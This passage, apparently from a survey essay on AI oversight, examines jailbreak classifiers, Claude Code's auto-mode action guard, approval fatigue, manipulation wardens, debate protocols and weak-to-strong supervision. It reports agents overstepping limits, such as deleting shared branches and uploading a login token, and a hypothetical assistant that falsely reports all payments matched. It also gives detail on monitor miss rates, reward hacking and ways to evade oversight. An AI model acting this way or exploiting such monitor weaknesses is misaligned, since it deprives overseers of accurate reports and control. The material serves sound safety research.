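The weights $\omega_t$ address a problem caused by labelling whole conversations. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. With equal weights, training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph. With these weights, passages that the probe scores as harmless hardly count, so its estimate can stay low until the dangerous part. The weights also penalise a confident false alarm in a harmless answer heavily. In an example with an open 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per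 token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier scores it too, and the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The two work well together because their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data. This is more encouraging than Alotaibi and Ahmed's result, in which a probe stopped almost none of the attacks that worked on its main model. But the correlations come from a fixed set of old attacks, and the researchers tested each pair on the same attacks they had used to choose its weights.

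The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Cost relative to the original | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
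| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute, with Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reporting that the final version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the main model. The same post describes the 0.05% refusal rate, measured over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop can't come from the new design, because a later implementation of the original design, shown in the table's first row, already had a rate of 0.073%, and the version without a probe refused slightly less often than the final one.

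The gain in robustness is less certain, because the testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours of attacks. At the original design's rate, that many queries would have produced three or four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final version may well be more robust, but the test doesn't establish by how much. Nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the version with the small classifier, using automated tools and substantial effort.

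OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first classifier only decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute checks it. A topic is easier to recognise than an attempt to get round the rules, but harmless biology conversations, such as those about students' homework, also go to the second classifier.

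### Approving an agent's actions

A weapons classifier can often judge a text by its content, but a guard on an agent's actions also has to know what the user wanted, because deleting a set of files may be the assigned task or a serious mistake. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Nobody had attacked these agents. They went beyond what the user had allowed while trying to complete the task, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

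Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, uses ordinary rules to let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since programmers can review and undo such edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its written policy contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions and a few exceptions. Whatever the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

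The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err towards blocking and answers with a single token, block or allow. If it answers block, the same model rereads the text and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published each stage's error rates.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
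|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

The 17% miss rate, nine misses in 52 cases, is the most relevant of these and the least certain. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They weren't quite random, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, and the classifier might miss a larger share of those. The false alarm rate is much more certain, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The sample of data leaks is also large, but the leaks are artificial, so the miss rate may not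 carry over to real ones.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the published rates, the classifier catches about eight of the ten. Its false alarm rate is 0.4%, so it also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, and only about one block in six is correct. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would still block about 40 harmless ones, and about one block in fifty would be correct.

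When auto mode blocks an action, it alerts the agent instead of the user, gives the reason, and tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, but an agent attempting something dangerous also gets more than one try. If each try had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier should give similar verdicts on similar actions.

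### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning

The classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the agent's tool results, which could contain injections. Anthropic tested a version that also received both, and it did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. Another version, which received only the actions, missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

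In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding more of the agent's text won't fix this, because the misleading evidence is in the user's messages. Anthropic tried rewording the policy but found no change whose benefit outweighed the other errors it caused.

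An agent with bad intentions might also take steps that each look innocent. Anthropic suggests that a separate monitor that does read the agent's reasoning could catch some of these.

### Should a guard only have to beat a tired human?

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked its users to approve such actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, slightly above the 93% Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task with Claude Code. The testers didn't know what the study was about. At some point in each session, Anthropic changed the text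 of one request to a clearly dangerous command.

Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers did worse as the session continued, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. But fatigue can't explain most of the gap between testers and auto mode, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

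These testers would also have added little as a second layer. They caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so this is another case of two guards tending to fail on the same inputs.

Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that performed best. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Developers may be more careful with their own code, and they seem to read some requests, because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

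Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores what approval fatigue would mean for how many actions an agent should refer to a person. In his simulation, a reviewer who has already handled $n$ requests judges the next one correctly with probability

$$r(n) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, n - C)\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $C = 25$ and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer had to check everything. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one bad request among many harmless ones. Turan says openly that the result follows from his assumption about fatigue. Anthropic's study supports the direction of that assumption but not its starting point, since his fresh reviewers make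 no mistakes. If real ones catch only 17%, asking them less often won't help much.

For many users, comparing the classifier to a tired human reviewer is fair, or even overstates the oversight they would otherwise have. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, so a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement for those users. The comparison is wrong for someone who would otherwise read every command before changing a live system. Anthropic agrees and still recommends that users review such changes themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this whenever his work touches production infrastructure.

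Comparing single decisions also leaves out how a guard changes the way people work. According to Vorwerck, Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If people let agents take many more actions, the total number of dangerous ones that get through can rise even though the guard misses a smaller share. Users of auto mode also all rely on much the same classifier, so they are exposed to the same mistakes, while tired people differ in what they overlook.

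The best test of auto mode is whether it reduces harm in actual use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is useful evidence, but users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

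### What outside testers found

Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic changed the classifier in response, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. On these, auto mode caught about half of what it had previously missed and missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes helped beyond the examples Anthropic was given.

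Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. However, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models without it, so the test provides little evidence about how well the classifier works.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has its own automatic check, called Auto-review. When Codex ran the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%, a reduction of about two thirds. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so neither Codex nor Auto-review faced an attacker who had adapted to it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

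There is less fully independent evidence. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding tools, all running the open model GLM-5.2. Attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time when the tools approved actions automatically, compared with 29.2% when they didn't. But automatic approval there meant skipping confirmations, not handing them to a classifier, so the result shows what a guard has to prevent without measuring how well one does it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode itself, but with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so it tested Anthropic's rules and instructions with a different network.

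### Warning the person instead

A guard can also leave the decision to a person and warn them only when something seems wrong. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 participants, who each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, where to invest, which business strategy to present, and how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the four, the adviser tried to manipulate the participant toward a hidden goal, such as choosing the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second model, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warden could not block anything or see the adviser's hidden reasoning.

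Manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser and had no special training. It helped most with the investment, where it reduced manipulation by 45 percentage points, and least with the hiring decision, where the reduction of 19 points could have been due to chance. It also made people distrust honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring decision, for example, it too often treated an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the person.

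Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model took the person's place. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden and 12.3% with one, while honest advisers' success rate fell by 14.8 points. The warden's ability mattered surprisingly little. On average, the least capable warden in each model family reduced manipulation to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. The theorems about weak filters don't rule this out, because they concern inputs constructed to defeat the filter, and these advisers were only told to persuade, not trained against the warden. Telling the simulated person to be sceptical also worked fairly well, so part of the wardens' benefit may come from general caution, though several wardens did better than this instruction.

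Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common and how harmful manipulation is. In the study with people, the warden prevented 35 bad decisions per hundred manipulative conversations and caused about nine per hundred honest ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative, or two in five using the simulation's figures. Few people face that much manipulation from their AI advisers. But if being manipulated is fifty times as harmful as wrongly rejecting honest advice, as it might be when deciding whether to give a stranger's program access to one's files, the threshold in the human study falls to about one conversation in 200.

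## How overseeing an AI agent differs from protecting a component

Suppose the payments assistant goes wrong twice in one week. On Monday it pays a forged invoice that has the plumber's name and a stranger's account number. On Friday the user asks it to match the year's 400 payments against the bank statements. Every document it reads that day is genuine, but it stops at payment 260 when a statement fails to load, then reports that all 400 payments match.

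A perfect guard against steering would have blocked Monday's payment but passed Friday's false report. Passing the report would have been correct for that guard, because nobody had tried to change what the assistant did, and the overseer is responsible for catching the false report.

An attacker can still manipulate an overseer that judges ordinary work perfectly. Suppose the overseer correctly judges every report, true or false, that the assistant would produce from genuine documents. It may still misjudge other reports, and an attacker can cause the assistant to produce one. For example, the attacker could put an instruction to the overseer in a payment reference that the report will quote, and an overseer that is a language model may follow it.

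A person would probably find the instruction odd, but people can be misled without such an instruction. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an overseer may verify the right claim and still be steered, because the more capable system chose which evidence to present. The assistant might truthfully report that the plumber overcharged in March but leave out the refund in April. The user can confirm the overcharge from the bank statement and still dismiss an honest plumber.

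### The two problems side by side

| | Guarding a component | Overseeing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | Usually someone who writes text that the model reads | The agent's own mistakes, shortcuts or goals |
| Correct verdict | Whether someone is steering the model | Whether the work is what the user wanted |
| What counts as failure | One miss can be enough | Often the error rate over many tasks |
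| Who moves last | The attacker, who can study a guard already in use | Often the overseer, who judges finished work |
| Time available | Usually seconds at most, before the model acts | Minutes to weeks, if the work can be undone |
| Questions and evidence | The guard decides on what it receives | The overseer can question the agent and demand records |

The columns describe typical cases, and some tasks have features of both. An overseer who has to approve an irreversible payment has little time and must avoid even one serious error. When developers train the agent on the overseer's verdicts, the agent adapts to them, so the overseer no longer moves last.

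A judge has to check more when a single failure matters than when only the average does. If 20 of the 400 payments are wrong, an overseer who checks 60 at random will find at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only one is wrong, the same 60 checks will find it 15% of the time. Sampling therefore suits an overseer who wants to know whether the bookkeeping is broadly reliable, but a guard that read only 60 of 400 e-mails would miss a single malicious one 85% of the time.

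The right to demand evidence also matters a great deal. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a person who questions a language model about one claim and checks selected details, accepting the claim once enough checks pass and rejecting it if any check fails. If each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, the paper can bound the probability that the person ever accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses. Choosing which details to check at random can provide that minimum. The assistant has to commit to its report before it learns which payments the user will look up, and it can't alter the bank's records.

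Every additional check also gives the user another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the user misreads one comparison in a hundred, the guaranteed probability that a correct report passes 60 checks is only $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for review lengths that keep both kinds of error acceptable for the effort the reviewer can spend.

The protocol is stricter about checks that another model carries out. A learned checker qualifies only if someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the model under review uses. As earlier sections showed, nobody has such a bound for the learned guards in use. Language models that act as judges agree well with people on average, but they favour some answers because of their position, length or authorship, and the model under review could exploit this.

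### Debate

A user can ask an AI agent anything, but still has to know what to ask. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, a second AI looks for the weak point in the first one's answer. The first debater, usually called Alice, defends the answer and breaks it into smaller claims. The second, Bob, challenges one of those claims as false, and Alice breaks it down further. They repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The argument narrows from the whole change to one function, then to a library that function calls, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

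If Alice's answer rests on a million steps and each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the early theory, which assumed an AI that can solve the hardest problems in the class PSPACE and a human who can solve only problems that take a moderate amount of time. Problems in PSPACE need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. With debaters that powerful, Bob always finds the false step.

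Because real debaters have limited computing power, one can make a false argument whose flaw the other can't locate. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a certain huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a standard test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so he can't tell which claim to challenge. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten more. Alice can win this way without knowing the factors either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this kind of argument had emerged in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing it.

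One solution, doubly-efficient debate, makes the debaters write out the complete argument. This lets an honest Bob win again but gives up most of the saving, because Alice has to document every part of the program in advance. Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, keeps the narrowing but has Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

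A round works as follows. Bob has already given a probability $\hat p$ for the claim under discussion. Alice splits the claim into $q$ smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for all their possible combinations of answers. The protocol draws one combination $z$ at random from Bob's probabilities and computes $M(z)$, which is 1 if those answers would make the larger claim true and 0 otherwise. Alice's reward is

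$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a\,\big(M(z) - \hat p\big),$$

where $a$ is her bet that Bob's earlier estimate was too low ($+1$), about right ($0$) or too high ($-1$). Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round. The counter $k$ falls to zero as the debate proceeds, so the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, and in the last round human judgement replaces $M(z)$.

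Alice's trick with the prime number no longer gains her anything. Bob answers that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that he has no idea which, so each of her claims is 90% likely to be true. This is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. If Alice picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, so she averages zero. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is.

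Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about this protocol. An honest Alice who can answer all the smaller claims, and whose argument is stable in a sense defined below, earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average in a debate with $d$ levels, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for every strategy Alice might use there is a Bob who holds her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

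where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. An Alice who is right on only 70% of questions therefore earns at most about 70% of what honesty guarantees. If training finds the best strategy for an Alice whose opponent adapts to her, she will answer nearly all questions correctly.

An argument is stable if it doesn't depend too sensitively on any of its parts. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In Friday's report, the claim that all 400 payments match fails if any one of them doesn't, so $\rho = 400$. The claim that fewer than 20 are wrong, supported by 400 apparent matches, has $\rho = 20$, because 20 matches have to turn out false for it to fail. The theory therefore captures the difference between an overseer who can tolerate a few errors and one who can't tolerate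 any. An honest Alice whose only arguments are unstable loses the debate even though she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish her from a dishonest Alice.

Other conditions limit the theorem's practical use. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion when Alice splits a claim into ten parts, so the number of parts has to stay very small. The guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over a collection of questions, not for each one. The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and repaired it, then joined as co-authors of the July 2026 version.

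Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, among them the same three researchers, have since removed the restriction to averages. In their protocol Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims at random with suitable probabilities. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published studies support a conclusion, and the rule is that a majority decides. If the conclusion is false, at least a sixth of all the studies must be ones she has misrepresented. Bob picks among the two thirds she counts as support, so his chance of hitting a misrepresented one is

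$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14.$$

The chance of following a lie through five levels of such claims is at least $(1/4)^5$, or one in 1,024, so the debate has to be repeated several thousand times for Bob to be confident of catching her. That is far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion branches in the complete tree, with 99 studies at each level. Honesty is now the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

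Debate does not address the guard's problem, because it treats human judgement as a black box. As Zhang and colleagues observe, formal work on debate takes human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. The theorems therefore do not cover a judge whom a debater can talk into a mistake, or one who follows an instruction hidden in a payment reference.

Experiments with real judges are less encouraging than the theory. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific developments, and to choose again after reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate helped, but guessing would have scored 50%, so these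 judges were still far from reliable. With weighted voting among several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When copies of the same model deliberated as a panel, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong corrected itself. These results matter for products because few companies will pay people to judge every dispute.

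Debate may be more useful for training models than for settling single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. With a critic arguing against each solution, the trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise learned to win by writing at length.

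### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Another approach doesn't try to reach a reliable verdict on each piece of work. It accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and asks whether a stronger model can learn the task from those flawed verdicts anyway. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues tested this with a small model in the role of the human. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the labels. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

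$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 84%, and the same strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered 80% of the gap.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls it counterintuitive that the strong student outperforms its weak teacher, since training rewards the student only for fitting the teacher's labels, and merely copying them would recover none of the gap. A plausible explanation is that the strong model already knows much of what the task requires, and the labels mostly indicate which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues got their best results by also rewarding the student for confident predictions. With that change, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap on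 language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it.

The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what an overseer does. Burns and colleagues called it a proof of concept and said they would not recommend deploying it. Students can also learn the teacher's errors, which sometimes happened in the original experiments, according to *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024). The 2026 paper cites studies of trained language models in which using too many teacher-labelled examples eventually erased the gain. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

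Such gains can be fragile, as a more recent result shows. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. A group of Claude agents then recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production.

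The kind of mistakes the teacher makes matters for the comparison with guards. If a clerk mislabels one invoice in ten at random, a strong model may well learn to do better, because the errors have no pattern to copy. But the model can learn a consistent mistake as a rule, such as always accepting invoices that include a polite notice of a new bank account. Attackers look for this kind of systematic error, so a high PGR on ordinary invoices is little evidence of how well the model handles forged ones.

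### How oversight changes as the gap grows

All these methods depend on how much weaker the overseer is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating at some game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

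An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. This rating measures skill at one game. The researchers measured general ability separately, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a player is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when no better play is possible.

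One study had language models play four games against each other, then used lines fitted to the results to estimate how an overseer would do against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
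| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in Debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, however, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, because more capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

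These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If the opponent is 500 points ahead in general ability and 300 ahead at the game, and both players' skill rises one point per point of general ability, the formula gives the overseer a 15% chance of success with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three. Nesting helps much more when the game already favours the overseer.

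The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because Engels and colleagues prompted models to act as adversaries and the games are much simpler than real work. The games also mix the two problems that this section separates, since in all four the overseer faces an opponent whose goal is to make it fail. Friday's assistant had no such goal. An overseer might easily catch the assistant's careless report and still lose most games against an equally capable model that was trying to hide something.

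### Guarantees for agents that take many actions

An agent may take thousands of actions, so somebody also has to decide which ones to check. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the agent help decide. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it, and the human can change the action only if the agent asked. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about costs and rewards, whenever the agent benefits from acting more independently, the human is no worse off. The model is meant for cases where people lose control by accident, because they misplace their trust or have too many actions to check. It wouldn't help with the forged invoice, since an assistant that believes the invoice is real has no reason to ask.

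The same researchers have since proposed a method that limits how often an agent does harm. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, which Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score $U(a)$. One of the options, $a_0$, is a cautious default such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every option as well, where $q_i(a)$ is the score from overseer $i$. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

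$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\big|.$$

An action that the overseers score very differently from the default needs a large advantage to be chosen. The number $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is, and it changes after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the action's harm, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the harm rate people will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one failure, so $\lambda$ stays level on average when one action in 20 fails. If failures came more often than that, $\lambda$ would keep rising until the system always chose the default, which is assumed to do no harm. The proof uses this argument to show that the average harm up to any time $t$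 is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers. With the target for accepting flawed solutions set at 5%, the system chose one in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the simplest solution would have solved 12.0% with no planted flaws, and always choosing the most thorough one would have solved 29.0% but accepted a flawed solution 55.0% of the time. The method therefore met its target, but lost most of the additional correct solutions that the agent's more thorough work could have provided.

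Few oversight methods have a guarantee that holds against an adversary, but this guarantee is still about an average. A 5% target permits 500 harmful payments in 10,000. After a long quiet period $\lambda$ will have fallen, so a patient attacker can strike when the system is least cautious. The update also requires someone to notice the harm, so Friday's false report would count as harmless until the user discovered it. Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to rare catastrophes and that other monitoring should cover those.

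### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the optimism about oversight rests on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Mathematics has clear examples. To multiply two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product $C$ of $A$ and $B$, one can draw a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

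which takes about three million. A wrong product passes with probability at most one half, so after 20 repetitions it passes less than once in a million. The check, which Zhang and colleagues use as an example, works however the product came about, even if a hostile system chose it. It only requires that $r$ be drawn afterwards.

An overseer can often arrange similar conditions. The user can require a list that pairs each payment with a line in the bank statement and, after the assistant delivers it, check a random selection of the pairs against the statement. The user then has only a few short comparisons to make, because the assistant has already done the long search.

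Some claims are harder to check. The user can easily confirm that a listed payment matches, but may have to search the whole mailbox again to confirm that the assistant left no invoice out of the list. Li and colleagues give an example from social science, in which an agent calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and reports only the most surprising one. The finished paper can look flawless because the fault lies in calculations that it doesn't mention. An overseer needs a record of everything the agent tried, and judging whether the agent's choices were reasonable may take as much expertise as the research itself.

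A guard is usually in this worse position. Passing an e-mail amounts to judging that nothing in it will make the main model do something the user didn't want, and the sender supplies no evidence of that absence. The attacker also chooses the e-mail after the guard's method is fixed, which reverses the order that made the random check work. Tramèr proved that, for image classifiers, detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, so a task that looks simpler may not be much easier.

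Checking the account number against an approved list helps the guard because nobody then has to establish that the e-mail is harmless. Like the user's random look-ups, this check compares a definite claim with a record that the attacker shouldn't be able to edit.

### When one check faces both problems

Many deployed checks, such as Claude Code's auto mode, have to do both jobs. A check on the assistant's payments would likewise have to stop both the payment to a stranger's account on Monday and a payment to the real plumber for an invoice the user has already settled.

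Hiding the e-mails from such a check protects it from being steered by them, but also hides some of the evidence it needs to judge the work. Google's critic in Chrome has the same limitation. Records from outside the mailbox, such as a list of paid invoices, are useful for both jobs and hard for a stranger to change.

Builders also need to test the two abilities separately. A set of honest mistakes with known answers can measure how well the check judges ordinary work, while an adaptive attack measures how well it resists an attacker. A check that does well on one test may still do badly on the other. For example, it could resist the attack but miss that the assistant stopped at payment 260.

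## What happens when a model is trained against a learned overseer

Suppose the builders of the payments assistant want to train it to keep better books. Nobody has time to read thousands of reports, so they train a second network to predict how people would rate a report, and they reward the assistant according to its scores. This learned overseer gives complete reports high scores because people tend to like them, but it can't open the bank statements to check them. If the assistant stops at payment 260, it gets a higher score for reporting that all 400 payments match than for reporting where it stopped, so training makes false reports like this more likely.

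Reinforcement learning tries many answers and reinforces those that score well, so along with good work it finds answers that the overseer scores too highly. The overseer therefore faces something like an adaptive attacker, even though nobody has set out to attack it. This attacker gets a score after every attempt and can make far more attempts than most.

### Helpers that the main model can exploit

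*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that this problem affects most plans for making advanced AI safe. These plans rely on helpers, networks that train or check the main model, such as the network that scores the assistant's reports or a second model that argues against its claims in a debate. The essay's best guess is that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit any current network that does a non-trivial task, including superhuman ones such as the Go program KataGo. If the main model is trained on the helper's verdicts, it can get a high reward by exploiting the helper, and the plan then fails.

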